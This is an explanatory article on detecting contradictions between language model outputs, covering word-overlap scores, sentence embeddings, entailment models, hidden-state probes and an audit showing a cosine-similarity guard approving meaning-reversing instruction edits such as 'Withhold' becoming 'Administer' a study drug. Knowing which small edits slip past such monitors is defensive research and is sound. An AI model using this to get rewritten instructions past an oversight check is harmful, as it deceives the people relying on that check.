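# Detecting contradictions between language model outputs: comparing the text or reading hidden states

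## What it means for two outputs to contradict each other

Contradiction detection means deciding whether two pieces of text make claims that cannot both be true. Computational linguists first worked on it with news reports and encyclopedia articles. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model that answers the same question several times may give conflicting answers. Many systems look for these conflicts and respond by asking again, searching for evidence or discarding an answer. Some of their detectors compare the generated text, while others read the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes that text. In both cases, "disagreement" can mean a contradiction, a harmless difference, uncertainty about the answer or plain error.

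### Why one model gives several answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The program then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. In *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), Barolo gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. If the program draws at random from these probabilities (sampling), two runs can pick different tokens at any step and then continue from different texts.

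The temperature setting, T, controls how randomly the program draws each token. If z is the model's raw score for a token, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z / T), so a temperature below 1 makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top token, which should produce the same text every time.

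The same prompt often produces different texts even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 distinct texts. The differences come from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the sum, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. These small changes can alter which token the model picks when the top two are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that such near-ties are common in models that write out their reasoning.

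A thousand texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was not a contradiction. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that checking whether two runs gave the same answer is trivial on a multiple-choice test, where an answer is one letter. Free text is harder to check because two answers can differ in wording without disagreeing.

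Many models also write a reasoning chain before the final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents the chain as a sequence R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, with one sentence per step, and separates it from the final answer A. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which splits chains at blank lines, counts dozens to more than a hundred steps with a model's thinking mode off, and hundreds to more than a thousand with it on. Two runs can therefore agree in A and differ in nearly every R. The steps can also be unsound when A is correct, because training that rewards correct answers does not force the steps to support them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of the answer and the validity of the derivation as separate questions.

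### Contradiction, difference, uncertainty and error

Six small cases, all easy for a person, pull these notions apart.

| Case | First text | Second text | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The bridge is closed on Sundays. | No cars may cross it on Sundays. | Same claim in other words |
| One-word reversal | The bridge is closed on Sundays. | The bridge is open on Sundays. | Contradiction |
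| Contradiction by arithmetic | The train left at 9:40 and took 50 minutes. | It arrived at 10:15. | Contradiction, visible after one addition |
| Compatible difference | The bridge is closed on Sundays. | The bridge opened in 1932. | Two claims that can both be true |
| Two chains | 12 × 15 = 180, by 120 + 60 | 12 × 15 = 180, by 110 + 70 | Same answer, different steps |
| Repeated mistake | A false answer | The same false answer, every time | Agreement on an error |

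Two statements contradict each other if they are about the same thing and cannot both be true. How strictly to read "cannot" is a choice. Under the strict logical standard, no possible world makes both true. In *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning discuss this standard but prefer a looser one, that the two are extremely unlikely to be true together, because it matches how people judge. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if there were two sales, yet most readers would call them contradictory. The bridge sentences also depend on interpretation, since a bridge can be shut to cars and open to people on foot. The reversal is a contradiction, and the paraphrase a paraphrase, only if the reader takes all the sentences to be about road traffic.

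This looseness can lead to compatible statements being labeled contradictions. Pielka, Schmidt and Sifa (2023), in *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules*, define a contradiction as a mismatch between statements that cannot hold at the same time, and acknowledge that telling a strict contradiction from a slight deviation is partly subjective. One of their examples of a contradiction pairs children who wave to their parents with children who wave to their friends. Children can do both, so by the strict definition this is a compatible difference, like the bridge's Sunday closing and its opening in 1932.

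Contradiction is a relation between two texts, whereas uncertainty is a property of a model and a question. A model is uncertain to the degree that it spreads its probability over answers with different meanings. A single answer does not show this spread, but ten sampled answers that contradict one another suggest it. Differences in wording alone do not, so semantic entropy, a score of uncertainty, groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

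If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone, and both may be false. If the train left at 9:40 and arrived at 10:20, for example, both sentences about it would be wrong. Answers can also be wrong without contradicting each other, which is called a self-consistent error. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 and a model gives 1923 in all of twenty samples. A detector that only compares the answers with one another would miss the error because they all agree.

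The two multiplication chains are the least obvious of the six. The addition 110 + 70 = 180 is correct, so whether the chains contradict each other depends on what 110 and 70 stand for. If the second chain uses 110 as the value of 12 × 10 and 70 as the value of 12 × 5, it contradicts the first chain twice, and its two errors cancel. If 110 + 70 is just another way to split 180, the chains don't conflict, but the second one gives no reason to think that 12 × 15 is 180. Comparing only the final answers can't distinguish these two readings.

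### Being about the same thing

Conflicting details make two texts contradictory only if they concern the same object or event. De Marneffe and her co-authors give the example of a text that says Pluto's moon is about 25 miles across and a sentence that says Titan's diameter is 5,100 kilometres. Both can be true because Titan is a different moon. Their system therefore discarded pairs that seemed to describe different events before it looked for mismatches. On one development set, this raised precision, the share of flagged pairs that really were contradictions, from 55.1% to 61.9%, but lowered recall, the share of real contradictions that the system caught, from 32.9% to 31.7%.

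Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same thing or event, which grammar alone does not settle. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) considers "An ogre does not snore" and "An ogre snores". Strictly, these may be about two different ogres, but the people who labelled SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, assumed there was one, and many of the dataset's contradictions depend on this assumption. World knowledge also matters. A report of five Iraqi soldiers killed near Beiji and a report of three killed near Adhaim probably describe two attacks, because attacks were frequent at the time. Kennedy was killed only once, so a text that places the murder in Texas contradicts one that places it in Washington. Sometimes the two sentences do not contain enough evidence to decide, as *Pairwise Representation Learning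 for Event Coreference* (2020) found among the pairs that its model had wrongly classified as different events.

Two answers to the same prompt are easier to compare because the question usually fixes the subject. In a long chain of reasoning, the subject is less certain. If one step says "the total is 120" and a step five lines later says "the total is 180", they may refer to two totals. Reported speech raises a different problem. If eyewitnesses said that a man jumped a turnstile and leaked documents suggest that he walked through calmly, both reports can be accurate as reports. Such pairs are not contradictions in strict logic, but de Marneffe and colleagues still mark them as contradictions because a reader who wants to know what happened would want the conflict pointed out.

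### How contradictions arise in language

The same paper sorts contradictions by what causes them. The percentages below are shares of two collections of contradictions. The first contains those in the development set of the third Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, a contest in textual inference. The second contains 131 contradictory pairs that the researchers gathered from news, Wikipedia and other existing texts.

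| Type | Example | Development set | Gathered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Capital punishment as a catalyst for crime / as a deterrent | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence / only judges can | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| Number | More than 50 dead at Qana / 28 dead | 8.8% | 29.0% |
| Factive or modal word | The bombers had not managed to enter / they entered | 5.0% | 6.9% |
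| Structure | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| Other wording | A commission clears a minister / it accuses her | 18.8% | 21.4% |
| World knowledge | Microsoft's Israeli branch dates from 1989 / Microsoft does | 27.5% | 13.0% |

Antonyms, negations and numbers are the easy types in this scheme because a program can often catch them with word lists and by comparing figures. They make up about a third of the contradictions in the development set and more than half of the gathered pairs. The researchers attribute this to facts changing as news develops (a death toll rises) and to parties describing the same event differently. Neither cause has much to do with why a language model's samples diverge, so there is little reason to expect the same mix in its outputs.

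The one-word reversal is an antonym case. The train example resembles a number case but is harder to detect. A numeric check works when two figures describe the same quantity, such as two death tolls. The train sentences give a departure time of 9:40, a duration of 50 minutes and an arrival time of 10:15, so no two figures can be compared directly. The conflict appears only after adding 50 minutes to 9:40, which gives an arrival time of 10:30 instead of 10:15.

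### What the detectors compute

A *sentence embedding* is a single vector, a list of numbers, that represents a whole text. A separate encoder model produces it, often by averaging the vectors it computes for individual tokens. The usual comparison between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training places texts near each other when they occur in similar contexts, whether or not they agree. Pielka, Rode and colleagues (2022), in *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models*, note that opposite words tend to appear in similar contexts, so their ordinary word embeddings are similar. "Open" and "closed" are an example.

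An *entailment model* classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, a task known as natural language inference (NLI). Entailment means that if the first text is true, so is the second. Contradiction means that the two texts clash, and neutral covers all other pairs, such as one text saying that a bridge is closed on Sunday and another saying that it opened in 1932. The order of the texts matters for entailment, since a full Sunday closure entails that no cars may cross, but a ban on cars does not entail a full closure. These models learn from labelled pairs, mainly from SNLI, a collection of over 570,000 pairs that crowd workers wrote about everyday scenes, so they also learn the labellers' idea of contradiction. Pielka and colleagues, for example, labelled "Tim sits next to the bathtub" and "Tim washes himself" a contradiction, although both would be true if Tim sat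 beside the bathtub and washed with a washcloth.

A language model is a stack of layers. At every token position it carries a vector, which each layer updates by adding to it. The vector at a given layer and position is called a *hidden state*. In Llama models, it can hold 4,096 numbers, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026). It also includes information from earlier tokens, which arrives through attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions. Researchers often read the state at the last token of a prompt because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, that position has access to everything earlier and the model uses it to produce the next token.

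A hidden state depends on context, so the same word can have different states in different places. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found this for identical tokens inside different kinds of reasoning step. Distance between states does not by itself show a contradiction. *StateSwap* (2026) gave models logically equivalent instructions for multiple-choice questions, one framed as supporting an option and the other as eliminating options, and the hidden states were still distinguishable.

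Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict some property from a hidden state vector. In the general scheme of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the original model maps an input x to an output y, and the probe maps an intermediate result f_l(x), taken at layer l, to a property z. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score s = w·h + b from the hidden state h, turns it into a probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and learns w and b from labelled examples. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses this form to detect hostile instructions hidden in a model's input. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can contain leftover information that no later computation uses.

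The usual measure of how well a detector separates two classes is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. If a detector scores two contradictions 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless pairs 0.6 and 0.1, the contradiction scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC means little unless the reader knows what counted as a positive case, because a detector that reaches 0.9 at spotting wrong answers may not reach 0.9 at spotting contradictions.

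AUROC also does not account for how common contradictions are. This matters for a gate, a rule that takes an action when a score crosses a threshold, because a larger share of its alarms are false when contradictions are rare. In the test portion of the third Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, 72 of 800 pairs were contradictions. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other pairs would raise about 58 true alarms and 73 false ones.

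### Separate encoding and joint reading

Detectors also differ in whether they process the two texts separately or together. In separate encoding, each text is turned into a vector on its own, and the detector compares only the two vectors. Any detail the encoder dropped from "closed on Sundays" is therefore unavailable when the detector compares it with "open on Sundays". In joint reading, one model processes both texts together, so attention can link "open" to "closed", or 10:15 to 9:40 and 50 minutes, before the model reaches a verdict. Encoder models such as BERT let every token attend to every other. The decoder models behind chatbots let tokens attend only to earlier ones, so the first text affects how the model processes the second, but the second can't affect how it processes the first.

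Text methods and hidden-state methods can each encode the two outputs separately or read them jointly. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings encodes the texts separately, while an entailment model, or a language model asked to judge the pair, reads them jointly. With hidden states, one can store a state for each answer and compare the stored vectors, or put both answers into a single prompt and apply a probe to the state that follows them. If a joint hidden-state probe beats cosine similarity on the train sentences, the improvement may come entirely from joint reading rather than from the use of hidden states.

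Encoding each answer separately, however, takes less computation than reading the answers jointly in pairs. Ten answers need ten encodings, after which all 45 comparisons are simple arithmetic. Joint reading needs 45 runs of the model, or 90 if each pair is read in both orders.

### What is compared with what

Most detectors compare one output with another, as in the bridge and train cases. Some instead compare steps within a single chain, where a contradiction need not be a fault. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cut chains off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. At some points, labelled "mid-guess" in the paper, the model was confident in an answer other than the one it finally gave. Thinking traces are partly meant for this kind of revision. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classed 18.8% of the steps in these traces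 as evaluation, compared with 5.4% in the tidier solutions that the models presented at the end. If a chain puts the train's arrival at 10:15, then rechecks the sum and changes it to 10:30, it contains two incompatible statements, but the correction improves it. A detector of step-level contradictions therefore has to check whether the later step withdraws the earlier one.

Researchers can also compare a model's text with what its hidden states indicate. *Causal Tongue-Tie* argues that models can encode the direction of a cause-and-effect relation that their yes-or-no answers fail to express. But a hidden state is a vector, so the text can contradict it only after a probe has translated it into a statement, such as "the count is 40", and the translation introduces its own errors.

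In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave six open-weight models strings of identical items to count and trained linear readouts of the running total from the models' hidden states. In early layers, the rounded readout matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. Once the strings were long enough that a model's answers went wrong, the readout from the earliest layer still rose with the true count, but more slowly, while the readout from the last layer fell. The hidden states therefore held some information about the count that the answer lacked, although no layer gave the exact count any more. Yet when Dai and Fan edited the readable count at the final token, the answer almost never changed.

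## Comparing wording and sentence embeddings

The simplest surface comparison counts the words that two texts share. The Jaccard score divides the number of distinct words that occur in both texts by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Sentences that contradict each other can share far more of their wording than sentences that agree. "The bridge is closed on Sundays" and "The bridge is open on Sundays" share five of their seven distinct words, for a score of 0.71. The first sentence and its paraphrase "No cars may cross it on Sundays" share only "on" and "Sundays" out of eleven distinct words, for a score of 0.18.

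| Case | Shared words / distinct words | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated mistake | All | 1.00 |
| One-word reversal | 5 / 7 | 0.71 |
| Two chains (numbers and symbols count as words) | 7 / 11 | 0.64 |
| Compatible difference | 2 / 9 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrase | 2 / 11 | 0.18 |
| Contradiction by arithmetic | 1 / 12 | 0.08 |

Treating high overlap as the warning sign instead would catch the reversal but miss the train example, whose two sentences share only the word "at". It would also flag a model whenever it repeated itself word for word. No single cut-off can separate both contradictions from the paraphrase, because the paraphrase's overlap falls between theirs.

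BLEU and ROUGE extend the count to sequences of words. BLEU, which researchers designed for scoring machine translation, finds the share pₙ of a text's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference text. It then combines the shares for n = 1 to 4:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B penalises short texts by equalling exp(1 − r/c) when the text's length c is below the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise. ROUGE comes from research on summaries. Its ROUGE-L version finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and takes the harmonic mean of the fractions of the two texts that this series makes up. ROUGE-L gives the reversal 0.83 and the paraphrase 0.31. BLEU restricted to one- and two-word sequences gives them 0.71 and 0.22, and full BLEU gives both pairs zero because neither shares a run of four words.

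### Matching by vectors

BERTScore replaces exact word matches with the similarity of token vectors. For each of the m tokens in text A, the scorer takes the highest cosine with any token in text B, and averages:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The same average from B's side gives P, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R). "Shut" can match "closed", but so can "open", because opposites occur in similar contexts. The other five words of the reversed sentence also have nearly perfect matches. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tested the one-sided version of this score, called MaxSim, on 5,964 pairs of sentences that differed by a negation, a swap of roles or a spatial word. MaxSim scored these pairs almost as if they were identical.

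Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings does not require matching tokens. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses that the encoder's training entirely determines which sentences count as similar.

A high cosine similarity may show little more than a shared topic. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared answers from four models with reference summaries. Every model's cosine similarity was between 99.1% and 99.5%, although one-word BLEU was only 0.57% to 7.58%. The paper's interpretation, widespread paraphrase, is doubtful because a faithful paraphrase would normally count as entailment. In the paper's own results, an entailment model labelled only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers as entailment and 86% to 90% as neutral.

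*From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) compared the cosine similarity of embeddings with a language-model judge's scores on 505 answers about the development of manufacturing processes, as a rough check of whether similarity tracks correctness. Similarity was above the median for 54% of the 428 answers that the judge accepted and 29% of the 77 that it rejected. It was somewhat informative about correctness, but the correlation was only 0.28.

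### How the scores compare with human ratings

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how similar a model's repeated answers were, then checked which metrics came closest to those ratings. Half of the 100 prompts were questions about short stories from the CoQA dataset, and half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each prompt went to one of three small open-weight models, which answered it ten times. The 2,976 participants each rated five pairs of answers from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent).

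The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the ratings. The correlation is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. USE is the Universal Sentence Encoder, a sentence-embedding model.

| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | CoQA | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | LMSYS | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
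| Llama | CoQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama | LMSYS | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | CoQA | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | LMSYS | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Over all pairs, the embedding model scored 0.01 higher than BLEU, so counting shared word sequences worked about as well as comparing embeddings. For Gemma and Llama, every metric did clearly worse on the real prompts than on the story questions.

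A metric that correlates well with these ratings may still detect contradictions poorly, because the participants rated how similar the texts were rather than whether they contradicted each other. In their instructions, a 2 meant that the texts share some details, as in "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together", and a 1 meant that they share only a topic. On this scale the bridge reversal would probably score higher than the harmless pair about Sundays and 1932, and a metric that reproduced the ratings perfectly would rank them the same way.

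Wu and colleagues then turned pair ratings into a consistency score. If s(rᵢ, rⱼ) is the similarity of two answers, the consistency of answer rᵢ among m answers is its average similarity to the others:

C(rᵢ) = Σ s(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (m − 1), summed over all j ≠ i

The average of C over all ten answers is the consistency of the prompt. Researchers usually test such scores by checking whether they predict correct answers. Wu and colleagues object to this test. They define consistency as how far a model keeps giving answers with the same meaning to a prompt, and argue that this may help predict accuracy but is a separate property. The model that always dates the bridge to 1923 is perfectly consistent but always wrong. Consistency can also be low without any error. Participants rated the consistency of the answers to "Write a recipe for a unique dessert" at only 0.30 (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), although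 ten different desserts do not contradict one another. The embedding model scored the same answers at 0.63.

The study also found an estimate that takes less computation and needs only the answer itself. The researchers combined 16 statistics of the model's token scores, such as the highest entropy at any token, and fitted the combination to the human ratings. It correlated with human judgments of an answer's consistency at 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the embedding model. Like the ratings, it estimates how much the answers vary in meaning but does not identify which pairs conflict.

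### Negated sentences and paraphrases

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. In one example, the original sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and people rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was. One of them gave the negation a cosine similarity of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. The ninth encoder gave both 0.95.

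On STS-B, a larger set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the result depended on how close the paraphrase was. For pairs that people rated between 0.8 and 1, the encoders ranked the second sentence above the negation about 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they ranked the negation higher about 52% of the time. Cao concludes that the encoders treat a negated sentence as roughly similar in meaning to the original.

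This kind of test confounds wording with meaning, because the negations keep almost every word while the paraphrases change several. An encoder that represented negation fairly well could still fail if its embeddings depended even more on wording.

### Holding the wording constant

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that this problem comes from the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, whereas restating it replaces most of the words. In Frias's texts, a natural reversal had a Jaccard score of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement scored about 0.06. The bridge sentences show the same pattern.

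Frias therefore built a test set that varies wording and meaning independently. Each original sentence has four variants. Two keep its decision and two reverse it, and in each of these pairs one variant keeps most of the wording and the other keeps little. Applied to "The bridge is closed on Sundays", with Jaccard scores in brackets, the design looks like this:

| | Most words kept | Few words kept |
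|---|---|---|
| Same decision | The bridge is shut on Sundays (0.71) | No cars may cross it on Sundays (0.18) |
| Opposite decision | The bridge is open on Sundays (0.71) | Cars may cross it on Sundays (0.20) |

The real test set has ten originals for each of two tasks, making 80 pairs. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other is to judge whether a rewrite preserves a constraint. Frias ran nine configurations of seven encoders on both tasks. Pairs with the same decision are the positive cases for the AUROC.

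A naive test compares the top right cell with the bottom left one. In 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, its AUROC was exactly 0.000 because every reversal scored higher than every agreement. In the other five, it was at most 0.040. When Frias compared pairs only within a column to balance overlap, the same configurations had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815, with medians of 0.740 on the first task and 0.728 on the second.

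Embeddings therefore carry some information about polarity (whether a text affirms or denies a claim), and test sets that don't control for word overlap make them look less sensitive to it than they are. The two best configurations, built on the encoders bge and mxbai, separated full reversals from paraphrases with equally high word overlap at an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. With overlap held constant, a reversal moved the embedding further than a restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without that matching, the restatement moved it further in all 180 cases. Frias briefly took this for a main finding, until a review exposed the flaw in the comparison.

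Wording still had the larger effect on these cosines, which separated pairs with high overlap from pairs with low overlap at an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000.

The choice of encoder also matters greatly. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) used encoders to score how similar a sentence is to its negation and to a lightly altered copy, then measured how far the two distributions of scores overlapped. An overlap of 0 means the encoder completely separates negations from light alterations, and 1 means it does not separate them at all. The overlap ranged from 0.02 for one encoder to 0.98 for another on a different dataset.

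Even a good ranking does not provide a usable cut-off. In Frias's data, the best cut-offs for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale, and a gate has no information about which kind of pair it is given. Frias tried five cut-offs from existing software and vendors' advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700, compared with 0.5 for a gate that always gives the same verdict.

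### A deployed guard and three repairs

Frias also audited a guard in a working system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings falls below 0.60. The guard caught none of the 56 edits he tested that broke the meaning. In one, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became "Administer the study drug...", and the cosine similarity was 0.96.

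The guard also never fired on 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every text. All 56 harmful edits had cosines of at least 0.832, far above the cut-off. By itself, the failure to catch any of them shows only that the cut-off was too low. But a better cut-off would not have helped much, since balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58 even when Frias tuned it on the test data.

The guard did worse on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on changed quantities or units than it did on negation. Its AUROC for negated instructions was 0.433 on the system's original test set and 0.442 on a separately written one, slightly worse than guessing. For weakened obligations it was 0.000 and 0.125, and for changed quantities or units 0.160 and 0.067. Such edits leave almost the whole sentence intact, so they score as more similar to the original than rewrites that keep the meaning do.

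Three repairs failed on the separately written texts. All the scores below treat 0.5 as chance, and the last row gives AUROC.

| Repair | Original test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder with mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with the Jaccard score | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an entailment model instead | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The combined score, which was meant to correct for how much wording two texts share, performed at chance on the new set, although Frias had predicted that it would pass. The correction depends on a stable relation between wording and meaning, but the faithful rewrites varied more in wording in the new set, with Jaccard scores of 0.06 to 0.79, compared with 0.11 to 0.50 in the original set. A team that tested the gate only on its own texts would have missed this failure and adopted it.

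The evidence against the entailment model, which reads both texts together, is weaker than the drop suggests. The new set contained 30 harmful edits and only ten faithful rewrites, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71. The result doesn't support simply swapping the model in, but the model may still do somewhat better than chance.

The audit is small. The balanced test set has ten pairs per cell, labeled by one annotator, and one model generated the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. Frias examined only one deployed system in full. The "separate" author of the new set was an isolated session with an AI model, and AI agents also reviewed the main claims. The evidence that this guard could not do its job is solid, but it is unknown how often other systems have the same fault.

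### Training embeddings to register contradiction

Another approach is to change what the embedding represents. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SPARSECL*, wanted to search a large collection for passages that contradict a given one. Training an encoder to place contradictory passages close together would also place some passages that agree close together. Two paraphrases of a sentence both contradict its negation, so both would lie near it and therefore fairly near each other.

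Their alternative looks at how two embeddings differ. If each coordinate stood for one aspect of meaning, a contradiction would change a few coordinates and leave the rest alone. The Hoyer score measures this kind of sparsity. For embeddings h₁ and h₂ with d coordinates,

Hoyer = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The first norm is the sum of the absolute differences, and the second is the Euclidean length of the difference vector. With four coordinates, a difference of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1, while (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2 − 4/2) / (2 − 1) = 0.

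In practice, embedding coordinates do not correspond to separate aspects of meaning, so the researchers trained the encoder to bring them closer to doing so. The training rewarded sparse differences between contradictions and penalised them between paraphrases. The median Hoyer score, which measures sparsity, was about 0.21 for both before training, and rose to 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.63 for contradictions. The researchers ranked passages by adding a weighted Hoyer score to the ordinary cosine similarity, which keeps the results on topic.

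The gains depended heavily on the dataset. They were measured with NDCG@10, a ranking score that is 1 when the right passages top the list of ten results. On two datasets with paraphrases and contradictions written by GPT-4, the score rose from about 0.60 to between 0.90 and 0.98. On Arguana, a collection of human debate arguments and their counter-arguments, it rose only from 0.66–0.73 to 0.70–0.80, depending on the encoder. This is partly because the best counter-argument in Arguana is often also the most similar text, so plain cosine already does well. When paraphrases of the arguments were added to the collection, the score for an encoder fine-tuned for cosine fell from 0.47 with one paraphrase to 0.23 with three, while the score for the version with the Hoyer score stayed at about 0.62.

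The synthetic contradictions are also less subtle than a one-word reversal. One describes ice hockey as a non-contact sport played on grass, in which players kick a leather ball. The same generator produced the contradictions used to train and test the method, so these scores may not carry over to other texts.

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, also use differences between embeddings, but they compare an answer with a body of reference text. They record how the embedding changes from each sentence to the next in that corpus, then measure how many standard deviations a change in the answer is from nearby changes in the corpus. On questions about US federal regulations, the average was 1.23 for answers that a language-model judge considered supported and 1.58 for those it considered contradicted. Unsupported answers fell in between, so the score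 measures distance from the corpus and does not isolate contradiction.

### Reweighting and its costs

Retraining may not be necessary if an embedding already contains the relevant information and cosine similarity gives it too little weight. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) supports this idea. It found that linear probes could read attributes such as topic, emotion and stance from sentence embeddings, although cosine similarity reflected none of them well. The probes' accuracy varied, from 10.7 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label for stance on climate change to no better than that guess on hate speech.

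Cao reweights the coordinates instead of changing the encoder. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can compute how much each coordinate helps to put a paraphrase above a negation. If v̄ₖ is the average contribution of coordinate k over a set of training examples, its weight is

wₖ = exp(a · v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a · v̄ᵢ)

The constant a controls how strongly the weights favour the useful coordinates. Cao applies the weights only to tasks that depend on negation and keeps the original embedding for all other tasks.

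On the STS-B test, the weights raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.9% but lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by one point. They helped more on SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark in which a negation and an antonym can cancel out, as in "not closed" for "open". The task is to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. Training on only 200 examples from the benchmark raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%, while weights that Cao learned on STS-B added only 2.4 points. As with Frias's repairs, most of the gain depended on training and testing with similar material.

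Training examples also determine which edits move a sentence's embedding furthest. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains an encoder on 50,000 sentences so that "I will probably go to school" lies closer to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school" does. That order makes sense for negation, but a guard for instructions also needs to detect when "must" becomes "should", the edit that Frias's guard ranked worst. Pulling hedged sentences towards the original could make that change harder to detect.

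Training an embedding too heavily on polarity makes it worse at ordinary uses such as measuring sentence similarity. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* trained a small add-on network only on polarity. Its output correlated with STS-B similarity ratings at 42 to 47 points out of 100, compared with 82 to 88 for the original embeddings. Attaching the new vector to the original one limited the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points.

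Ralev and colleagues found a similar drawback when they fine-tuned four encoders for search. About a fifth of the training examples taught the encoder to separate sentences that differed by a negation, a swap of roles or a spatial word. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding these examples lowered performance on unfamiliar search tasks by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. It also lowered the cosine similarity of negated and spatially reversed pairs, but the improvement for swapped roles was less clear.

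The researchers explain the conflict geometrically. If a sentence's vector must stay close to the vectors of its parts, it ends up near their sum, which is the same in any order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" therefore get nearly the same vector. The argument adapts a proof about models that match images with text, and the researchers give only an informal version for text alone. It describes a tendency in encoders, not a fixed limit, which fits with Frias's finding that some encoders distinguish such reversed sentences fairly well.

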